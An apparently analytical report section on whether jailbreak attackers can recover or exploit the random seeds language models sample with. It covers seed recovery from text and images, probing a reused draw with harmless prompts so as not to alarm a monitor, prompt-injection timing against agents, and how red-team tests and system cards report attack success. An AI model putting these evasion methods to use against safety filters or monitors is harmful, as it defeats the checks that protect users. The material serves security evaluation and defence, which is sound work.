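The closest parallel to purification is a prompt that produces a harmful answer only on rare draws. Running the shared-seed test described earlier on many such prompts would give a lower bound on how much disclosing the seed helps an attacker.

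## Can an attacker work out the seed from outputs?

In the image experiments, the researchers gave the attacker the random draws. A real attacker may be able to calculate them, because every sampled token reveals some information about the seed.

### Counting the seeds that survive

Suppose the seed is one of 4.3 billion possible 32-bit values. The attacker has the model, the prompt and the settings, and can run the generator on any candidate seed. If the answer starts with "Sorry", which had probability 0.6, the attacker can rule out every seed that would have produced a different first token. About 60% of wrong seeds also produce "Sorry", so about 2.6 billion candidates remain.

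In general, a token with probability *p* leaves about a fraction *p* of the wrong seeds, under the segment method and the ratio method alike. After tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>*, the expected number of wrong seeds still in the running is

2<sup>32</sup> × *p*<sub>1</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>* = 2<sup>32 − *I*</sup>, where *I* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p<sub>i</sub>*).

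*I* is the total surprise of the text in bits. At 32 bits, about one wrong seed would also produce the text. At 42 bits, the chance that any wrong seed would do so falls to about 1 in 1,000. If tokens average half a bit each, 42 bits takes 84 tokens, roughly a paragraph.

An attacker needs only a little more text to work out a longer seed, but has to try far more seeds. The times below are extrapolated from the fastest search by Mächtle and colleagues, which tried all 32-bit seeds in about 12 seconds on one graphics processor.

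| Seed length | Tokens needed at half a bit each | Time to try every seed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 84 | 12 seconds |
| 64 bits | 148 | 1,600 years |
| 128 bits | 276 | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years |

A page of text therefore contains enough information to identify even a 128-bit seed, but nobody could find it by trial and error. A 64-bit seed is less secure, since 10,000 such processors could try every possible value in about two months.

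### Recovering seeds from text

Mächtle and colleagues tested the search on six open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Each model wrote 125 answers of up to 500 tokens, using its default settings and a new random 32-bit seed for each answer. Given the prompt, the search found the right seed for 84.5% of the answers, taking 34 seconds on average when it succeeded. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of text. The last column comes from a similar set of answers.

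| Kind of text | Seeds recovered | Tokens with no real alternative |
|---|---|---|
| News in English | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| News in German | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| Stories | 92.7% | 3.9% |
| Answers to medical questions | 80.0% | 8.1% |
| Computer code | 56.7% | 24.4% |

Mächtle and colleagues attribute the low rate for code to its many brackets, keywords and indentation, which the model can predict almost perfectly. A token with probability near 1 rules out almost no seeds. But losing a quarter of the tokens would by itself require only about a third more text, so many of the other tokens in code are probably very predictable too.

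In 72 of the 116 failures, the program found no unique seed. In the other 44, it reached its 100-second time limit because finished text doesn't show where one token ends and the next begins. "Hello" could be a single token or "Hell" followed by "o", and the program had to follow each possibility separately. An attacker who let it run longer would probably do somewhat better.

An attacker who doesn't know the prompt can still recover the seed, though it is harder. The attacker can feed the answer to the model after an empty prompt and get approximate segments. Even the right seed's draws miss some of these segments, so the attacker counts how many of each seed's draws fall inside and picks the seed with the most. In the experiments, the right seed's draw fell inside the approximate segment about 68% of the time. Having GPT-4o guess the missing prompt did no better than leaving it empty.

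A rough calculation shows why length matters so much here. Suppose a wrong seed hits half of the segments by luck:

| Tokens | Hits for the right seed | Hits for a typical wrong seed | Hits for the luckiest of 4.3 billion wrong seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 50 | about 80 |
| 300 | 204 | 150 | about 204 |
| 700 | 476 | 350 | about 432 |

The measurements follow this pattern. Seed recovery almost always failed at 100 tokens, improved fastest between 300 and 600, and reached a 100% success rate for most combinations of model and text by 600–800 tokens. At the longest length available, 24 of the 30 combinations had reached 100%. Code was again the exception, and recovery from code never worked for two of the models.

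Those figures are for a temperature of 1.1, the best setting in an earlier test. Each combination also rests on at most ten answers. The earlier test shows how quickly recovery gets worse at lower temperatures, even though it searched only a million candidate seeds:

| Temperature | Seeds recovered without the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 2–3% |
| 0.5 | 17–19% |
| 0.7 | 42–46% |
| 1.1 | 66–74% |

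(The ranges cover different limits on how many of the most probable tokens the software considers.) A low temperature makes the most probable token almost certain. In the running example, the probability of "Sorry" rises from 60% to 98% at temperature 0.1, so seeing that token rules out only 2% of the wrong seeds instead of 40%.

The attacker in these experiments also had several advantages. The models ran in llama.cpp on a computer the researchers controlled, and each answer started a new stream of random numbers. The attacker had the complete answer, the settings and the model's token probabilities. If the attacker didn't know the prompt, the top-p threshold also had to be 1. With a lower threshold, sometimes only one token is left and llama.cpp skips the draw, so an attacker without the prompt can't tell which draw belongs to which token.

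A hosted service may meet few of these conditions. If many requests share a generator, the attacker also has to find the answer's place in the stream. With a million possible starting places, the 12-second search would take about 139 days, and other users' requests may take draws in between. Hidden reasoning also uses draws. If the server uses a published default seed, though, the attacker only has to find the place in the stream. Mächtle and colleagues write that they verified a version of their method for vLLM's ratio rule, but they give no success rates for it and did not test a busy server.

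### Recovering seeds from images

In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) recovered seeds from AI-generated pictures. The seed determines the noise a diffusion model starts from, and traces of that noise survive in the finished picture. Their program doesn't need the prompt. It converts the picture into the model's internal representation, computes the starting noise for every candidate seed and picks the seed whose noise matches most closely.

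The official program for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 chose its seeds from only about 100,000 values. Researchers recovered the seed in all 1,000 trials, in about 85 seconds each. Other programs appeared to use longer seeds, but PyTorch keeps only the last 32 bits of the seed when it generates random numbers on a CPU. Two 64-bit seeds that differ only in their first 32 bits therefore produce the same noise.

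The team also tested 895 pictures from CivitAI, a website where people share AI-generated images and often publish the seeds. The program distinguished the right seed from 100,000 decoys for 95% of the pictures. A search through all 32-bit seeds found the right one for all 50 pictures tried, taking about 140 minutes per picture on two server processors. The researchers chose those 50 from pictures they already knew came from the weak generator, so the 100% success rate doesn't apply to the whole site.

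They used the seeds to reconstruct secret prompts, which some artists sell. With the right seed, an attacker can test a guessed prompt by generating a picture from the same starting noise and comparing it with the original. In a test with 50 prompts, a wrong seed lowered reconstruction quality by about 5% on average.

### What a cryptographic generator adds

The search times for longer seeds assume that an attacker must try every seed, but many generators allow shortcuts. The Mersenne Twister has an internal state of 19,937 bits, far too many to guess, but each bit it outputs is 0 or 1 according to whether the sum of certain state bits is even or odd. Under the segment method, a token whose segment lies entirely below 0.5 reveals the first bit of its draw, which gives the attacker one equation. With somewhat more than 20,000 such equations, a computer can solve for the whole state in minutes,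 even if the state was initially filled with perfect randomness.

Cryptographers design their generators so that no feasible computation can distinguish the output from true randomness. This also rules out recovering a long seed, because anyone who found the seed could distinguish the output from true randomness by checking that the seed reproduces it. Nobody has proved that any practical generator meets this standard, so confidence in the established ones rests on many years of failed attacks.

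The seed must also be long and secret, since no generator can protect a seed that an attacker can guess. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* describes an official PyTorch extension that encrypts the Mersenne Twister's output but still starts from a 32-bit seed, so an attacker can still search for the seed. The extension's other mode uses secure randomness but doesn't let users set a seed, and artists need to set one to reproduce and refine a picture.

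*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* recommends ChaCha20, a standard cryptographic generator, with a 256-bit seed. Producing the noise took about eight times as long with ChaCha20, but that step had previously taken at most 0.037% of the time needed to make a picture, so the whole process became less than 0.3% slower. The study gives no figure for language models, where the ratio method needs a random number for every candidate token.

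### What a recovered seed is worth

By the time an attacker has recovered a seed from an answer, the answer is already finished. The seed helps with the next attempt only if it says something about draws still to come, which happens in three situations:

- The system uses the same seed again.
- The generator keeps running, so that later requests continue the same stream.
- The attacker can predict the next seed from the last one or from the time. If the seed is the clock time in milliseconds and the attacker knows the starting time to within a minute, only 60,000 candidates remain.

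None of these applies if every request gets a new, independent seed, even one of only 32 bits.

Even within a single request, an agent may write thousands of tokens from one seed before it opens a web page that an attacker controls. If the attacker can follow the transcript as it grows, they could in principle recover the seed from the early tokens, then word the page to exploit the later random draws. Drawing a new seed for each step would prevent this.

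A cryptographic generator with a long secret seed protects a continuing stream, but it doesn't make a reused seed safe. Suppose a server restarts from the same secret seed for every request, so that the first draw is always 0.4217. The attacker can't compute the seed, but they can locate the draw using harmless prompts that wouldn't alarm a monitor. If the model answers a prompt "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the answer shows whether the draw is above or below 0.5. A prompt with the boundary at 0.25 narrows the range further. If the attacker can keep halving the range, ten answers locate the draw to within about 0.001. They can then look for a harmful prompt whose "Sure" segment covers that range.

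### Learning hidden randomness through questions

Computer scientists have studied this weakness in streaming algorithms, programs that summarise more data than they can store. The program with hidden plus and minus signs from the first section is a streaming algorithm. It estimates the sum of the squared counts of all items. If item A has appeared three times and item B twice, the sum is 9 + 4 = 13.

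The simplest version that Woodruff and Zhou describe stores one number, a running total. The program adds an item's sign (+1 or −1) to the total when the item arrives and subtracts that sign when the item leaves. Its estimate is the square of the total. In the example, the total is 3*s*<sub>A</sub> + 2*s*<sub>B</sub>, and its square is 9 + 4 + 12*s*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub>. The last term is equally likely to be +12 or −12, so the estimate is right on average for data fixed in advance.

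Programs of this kind are *linear sketches*: they store only weighted sums of the counts, with weights chosen at the start. The attacker keeps each item that raises the estimate and removes the rest, as in these first five steps:

| Item added | Its hidden sign | Total | Published estimate | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 1 | 1 | Keep |
| 2 | − | 0 | 0 | Remove |
| 3 | + | 2 | 4 | Keep |
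| 4 | − | 1 | 1 | Remove |
| 5 | + | 3 | 9 | Keep |

The data now contain three items, so the right answer is 3, but the program reports 9. With 1,000 possible items, about 500 will share the first one's sign. If the data contain one of each of those, the program will report about 250,000 instead of 500. The attacker can also make the estimate far too low by adding a million copies each of items 1 and 2, which they know have opposite signs. The right answer is then two trillion, but the program reports 0.

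The attack works without the seed. It would succeed just as easily if ChaCha20 had produced the signs, because the estimates themselves reveal them.

Practical versions average many totals, each with its own signs. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) shows that this only delays the attacker, even one who can't remove items. After a large first entry, the attacker adds new items one by one, each of which raises the right answer by exactly 1. If the estimate rises by less than 1, the item's signs mostly disagree with the data so far, and the attacker adds a second copy. The data fill up with items that partly cancel one another, and the estimate falls below the right answer. With *t* totals, a number of additions proportional to *t* makes the estimate wrong by more than a factor of two, so doubling the memory only doubles the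 number of additions the attacker needs.

Woodruff and Zhou report that if attackers can also remove items, no linear sketch can stay both small and accurate over a long stream. But they describe a recent non-linear program that uses little memory and withstands adaptive attackers on the same task.

Cryptography does help in some cases, such as counting distinct items. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues have the program scramble each item's name with a secret key before processing it. Repeating an old item doesn't change the count, and all new items look alike after scrambling, so the attacker gains almost nothing by choosing particular items. This defence needs hardly any extra memory, but it assumes that the attacker's computing time is limited.

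### Hiding the random bits

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also propose a defence against attackers with unlimited computing power. The program runs many copies of the sketch with independent random signs, but publishes an estimate from only one at a time. It repeats that estimate until the true value has changed noticeably, then retires the copy and moves to the next. By the time the attacker learns anything about a copy, the program has stopped using it. If the value can only grow, from 1 to a trillion, and the program updates its answer at every 10% increase, it needs about 290 copies. But if the attacker can push the value up and down, the program may need a new copy for each change.

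*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) reuses copies safely by borrowing a method for protecting personal data. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's record can affect what a program publishes. Formally, a program *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

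Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e<sup>ε</sup>* Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

With small *ε* and *δ*, an observer can't tell much about any single record. Here the "records" are the secret random bits of the copies, not personal data. The version that Woodruff and Zhou present works like this:

1. Start many copies of the sketch, each with its own random bits.
2. For each question, collect an answer from every copy.
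3. Publish a value close to the median, chosen with some added randomness so that no single copy has much influence.

In the earlier attack, the attacker gradually tailored the questions to one set of signs. Here the attacker can't do this, because the published answers reveal too little about any copy. Suppose each copy would answer a question fixed in advance correctly, meaning within the allowed error, with probability 2/3. A theorem about differential privacy implies that even if the attacker adapts the question to all the earlier answers, the share of copies that answer correctly is almost certainly at least 2/3 − 1/10 = 17/30, or about 57%. When more than half of the copies are correct, their median is too, and the margin above one half leaves room for the added randomness.

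Each answer still leaks a little. The total leak over *Q* questions grows roughly with √*Q*, so the program needs about √*Q* copies, times some logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, 10,000 questions require 100 copies instead of 10,000.

Beimel and colleagues extend the method to programs that must run indefinitely. After a set number of steps, their program restarts all the copies with fresh random bits, so nothing the attacker has learned is still useful. One of their examples tracks the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal would split a network. With *n* nodes, each update takes time proportional to about *n*<sup>3/4</sup>, compared with *n*<sup>1/2</sup> for a program that only withstands an oblivious adversary. For a million nodes, that is roughly 30 times as long.

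Some tasks unavoidably require more memory when the attacker is adaptive. *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming using the Bounded Storage Model*, by Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, constructs a task that needs at least *w* units of memory against an adaptive attacker, but only on the order of (log *w*)<sup>2</sup> for data fixed in advance. The proof builds on the statistical problem of estimating facts about a population from a sample of *n* people. The sample can support an enormous number of accurate estimates if the researcher fixes all the questions beforehand, but no efficient method can guarantee accuracy for more than about *n*<sup>2</sup> questions if each may depend on the previous answers. The result also shows that the privacy defence's square-root increase in memory is close to the best possible for a general method.

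These defences work for programs that publish numbers, but not for chatbot answers, which have no meaningful median. An operator could adapt the idea to a safety filter by running many copies with different secret settings and publishing a slightly randomised majority verdict. But if the filter can easily choose new settings for every request, doing so is simpler. The privacy method is more useful for randomness that is hard to replace, such as a secret that the developers built into a model during training.

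## What do red-team evaluations assume about randomness?

An outsider's chance of recovering a seed depends on the generator, the length of the seed and how long it stays in use. Published reports of safety tests may omit these details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, describes four tests of resistance to attack. It does not state the temperature for any of them, or whether the testers fixed or recorded the seeds.

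### What developers report

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Attempts | Does the attacker adapt? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak prompts | Not stated | No | Average share of attacks refused |
| Conversations with an attacking program | Up to *n* | Yes | Worst result in *n* attempts |
| Automated prompt injection | Not stated | Not stated | Average per query |
| Prompt injections from Gray Swan | 1, 10 or 15 | No | Chance of at least one success, averaged over behaviours |

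People or programs wrote the fixed prompts and Gray Swan's attacks before Astra had answered anything, so these amount to an oblivious adversary. The attacking program in the second row reads each answer and changes its approach, so it is an output-only adversary. None of the descriptions includes an attacker who knows the random draws.

The scores can't be compared directly because the two tests used different attacks as well as different numbers of attempts. Astra resisted 99.79% of the automated prompt injections, so 0.21% succeeded. On Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

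OpenAI calls the score in the second row "worst-case" because the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts. This covers only the worst of OpenAI's own attempts, and another attacker might do better with *n* attempts.

Anthropic has also published results by number of attempts. The news site VentureBeat reports February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Prompt injections against the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards on, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, although an attack with a 1.5% chance of success per attempt would also fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time.

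An attack success rate can be a percentage of scenarios or of attempts. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, gives a rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. This is a very good result if it means that attacks succeeded at least once in only 0.41% of scenarios. But if 0.41% of all attempts succeeded, there were 0.82 successes per scenario on average, and the share of scenarios with at least one success could be anywhere from 0.41% to 82%.

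(These examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's practice may differ.)

In some tests, the randomness comes from the attacker's own model. The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network without human help, and the model broke in on all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Keeping the seed secret would not help a defender here, because whoever runs the attacking model can rerun it and keep the best result. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, and a defender should care about that run at least as much as the average one.

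Each such figure applies to one version of a model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI changed GPT-6.2's boundary for high-risk requests after seeing the model's resistance to jailbreaks decline.

### Tests that leave chance out

Many academic tests score a single greedy answer, so the random seed has no effect. Beyer and colleagues classified common attacks by how many versions of a prompt they try and how many answers they draw from each version, and found that none drew more than one. For GCG, an attack that repeatedly improves a string of tokens added to the request, producing that one answer takes less than 0.01% of the attack's computation. A tester could therefore draw many more answers with almost no extra computation.

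A greedy score is reproducible apart from numerical noise, but if answers are sampled in deployment, it describes a system that most users never use. The score can be too low or too high, since the prompt with a 0.1% chance of "Sure" scores 0% and a prompt with a 51% chance would score 100%.

Some attacks are designed to exploit random sampling, and greedy scoring would miss most of their effect. Beyer and colleagues built a proof-of-concept attack that searches for a prompt that makes the model as uncertain as possible about how to begin its answer, rather than one that makes "Sure" the most probable first token. The attacker then samples many answers and keeps the most harmful.

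### Advice about secret randomness

The advice has changed several times. Lucas and colleagues describe a 2018 defence that randomly transformed each picture, which its developers wrote made their image classifier "much more robust". Attackers then overcame the defence by using the same transformations while preparing their pictures. The general form of this method is averaging over many draws, as described earlier.

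The 2019 advice from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues allowed defenders to treat fresh randomness as secret, but Lucas and colleagues argued in 2023 that defences meant to withstand fully informed attackers should avoid randomness wherever possible, partly because it makes defences hard to check. If the draws are fixed, a tester can check points near an image one by one for classification errors, and the results won't change between runs. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps with some proofs and against attackers who can only send queries.

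In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built an attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request, then swaps tokens one position at a time and keeps the swaps that help. They tested it on 50 requests and three open language models. With no defence, or with any of four defences that don't use randomness, the models refused between 0% and 2% of the attacked requests. With three defences that randomly alter the prompt, they refused between 62% and 88%.

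Chen and colleagues expect the true robustness of the random defences to be low, and think that the randomness interfered with their search for attacks. They point out that an attacker who may add 20 tokens can change what a request appears to mean. For example, the attacker could add an instruction to answer by refusing and explaining the danger, which might cause a safety detector to classify the request as harmless. This is a plausible argument that better attacks exist, but it doesn't demonstrate one.

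Their result could have two explanations, and the measured refusal rate would be the same under both. Perhaps every added string works on only a few draws, in which case the defence depends on the attacker not knowing the draw. Or perhaps some string works on 90% of draws and the search failed to find it, in which case a better search would defeat the defence even if the seed never leaked.

### Why a measured rate is only a lower limit

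Chen and colleagues also measured how much the result depends on the details of the attack. The figures below are all for the same model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct), 50 requests and defence (a filter that rejects improbable-looking text).

| Version of the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack, up to 500 steps | 99.3% |
| The same, up to 100 steps | 88.0% |
| 100 steps, using gradients to choose tokens | 42.7% |
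| 100 steps, starting afresh for each request | 36.0% |
| 100 steps, text split into tokens differently in the search and the final test | 9.3% |
| 100 steps, ignoring the filter during the search | 8.0% |

A tester who tried only the last version might have reported that attacks succeed 8% of the time. The search's own random choices also affect the success rate. The version that used gradients succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of requests with three different seeds.

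In general, let *V* be the highest success rate that any adversary in the chosen class can reach. A tester tries some finite list of attacks *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A<sub>m</sub>* from that class, so

max<sub>*i*</sub> Pr[*A<sub>i</sub>* succeeds] ≤ *V*.

Running each attack more often makes the left-hand side more precise, but only better attacks bring it closer to *V*. In practice, the left-hand side can exceed *V* only through sampling error or a judge that flags harmless answers.

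Even when the tester knows the seed, the measured success rate isn't an upper limit on an attacker's. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts on a shared set of seeds and finds that, for 9.5% of the seeds, at least one prompt works. Somebody may later invent a jailbreak that works on 30% of seeds, and an attacker using it would succeed 30% of the time without knowing the seed. The worst-case success rate over all possible prompts is always at least as high when the attacker knows the seed as when the seed is hidden, but the rate a tester measures with known seeds can be lower than both.

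In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic writes of Claude Fable 5.1 that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". That is the result of a search, and a longer search might find one.

### What a proof can add

A proved upper bound covers every attack in a class, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Random masking gives a simple example. Suppose a safety detector reads a copy of each request in which every token is hidden with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It flags a certain harmful request in 99% of these random copies. An attacker now replaces *d* of the tokens. With probability 0.9<sup>*d*</sup> all the replaced tokens are hidden, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen anyway. The probability that it flags the request is therefore still at least

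0.99 − (1 − 0.9<sup>*d*</sup>).

This is 52% for six replacements and 47% for seven. If the system uses the majority result over a very large number of copies, replacing up to six tokens will not get the request through. The drawback is that the detector has to recognise harmful requests from a tenth of their tokens.

Chen and colleagues calculate bounds of this kind for more general random changes. They know only how often the detector flags the original request, so they assume the least favourable detector that fits this rate. Such a detector starts with the random copies that are most likely to come from the original request relative to the altered one, and flags copies in that order until it reaches the 99% rate observed for the original request. The chance that the altered request produces one of the flagged copies is then the lowest flagging rate the attacker could cause. This is a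 version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable combination of items.

Their proven guarantees are small. For a detector based on GPT-4o, with tokens randomly replaced by others, the guarantee covers changes to 2.02 tokens on average. For one based on Llama-3-8B, it covers 6.41 tokens if the attacker may change only an added section at the end. When their attack added 20 tokens, a detector with this type of defence still had more than 60% measured robustness. The true robustness against an attacker who can add 20 tokens is unknown, because the proof doesn't cover that many and the attack gives only a loose upper limit.

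Even a proven bound can depend on whether the attacker knows the seed. The bound for random masking averages over the masks. An attacker who knew which tokens the detector would see could change exactly those, and a single change might be enough. As in the image experiments, a vote over many copies would make this knowledge much less useful. The proof also covers only a detector's response to a limited number of changed tokens, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

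### The case for assuming a known seed

Security should depend on secrets that someone has identified and is protecting. If nobody has listed the seed as a secret, it probably won't be protected as one. vLLM, for example, uses a public default seed of 0. A bound that assumes a hidden seed without stating it also depends on server settings that readers can't check.

One reply is to add the seed to the list. Drawing a new seed from the computer's secure random source for every request takes little computation, and the 2019 advice allows it. Supporters of the known-seed assumption can respond that this protects the system only until somebody changes the configuration, and that a seeding fault is hard to notice because the outputs still look random.

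Supporters of known-seed bounds can also argue that a proved limit of 1% against attackers who know the seed would still hold if the seed leaked, so the company wouldn't have to withdraw its claim after a break-in. This advantage is much smaller if every request gets an independent seed.

Reproducibility is the argument for a known seed that testers feel most directly, but they can record a seed for colleagues without assuming that attackers have it, and a test on one fixed seed covers only one draw. The better version of the argument is that randomness confuses the testers' search for attacks, as described above. If they know the draws, it no longer does, so an attack that still fails is better evidence about the system. Opponents answer that this search looks for the wrong kind of attack, because it finds attacks that suit one draw, whereas an attacker without the seed needs an attack that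 works on many.

### The case against

The main objection to a known-seed bound is that it may be near 100% for every system. Suppose each prompt independently has a 1% chance of success against system A and a 0.01% chance against system B.

| Attacker | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden seed, one attempt | 1% | 0.01% |
| Known seed, choice of 1,000 prompts | 99.996% | 9.5% |
| Known seed, choice of 10,000 prompts | Practically 100% | 63% |
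| Known seed, choice of 100,000 prompts | Practically 100% | 99.995% |

B is a hundred times safer against an attacker who gets one attempt and can't predict the random draw. But a bound has to cover every prompt an attacker might have, so if the attacker knows the seed, the bound on attack success is about 100% for both. Anonymity proofs had the same problem when they assumed a scheduler with access to too much information, and sound protocols failed along with bad ones.

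Supporters can reply by measuring the attacker's effort instead of the success rate. For a given seed, an attacker needs about 100 tries on average to find a prompt that works against A and about 10,000 against B, so B again ranks as harder to attack. They can add that a system that refuses on every draw, whatever the prompt, would score 0% even with known seeds, so a score near 100% means the system's refusals depend partly on luck. But the effort figures are only measurements, and a cleverer search could lower them.

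The other complaint is that known-seed bounds are unfair to the defender. Someone typing into a chatbot can't see a fresh seed, but a known-seed bound rates the provider as if they could. It also rates a provider that guards its seeds the same as one that publishes them, so it gives providers no reason to guard them.

Testers often give attackers unrealistic advantages. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the released product, and the UK institute switched safeguards off. Chen and colleagues defend tests that assume fully informed attackers, arguing that less informed attackers shouldn't be stronger. However, OpenAI states that its jailbreak results measure only one layer of protection. A success rate that assumes the attacker knows the seed would need a similar caveat, because readers could easily mistake it for the success rate of real attacks.

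Supporters also argue that an attacker who knows the seed can stand in for one who keeps trying. But a tester worried about repeated attempts can count them directly, as ASR@*N* does.
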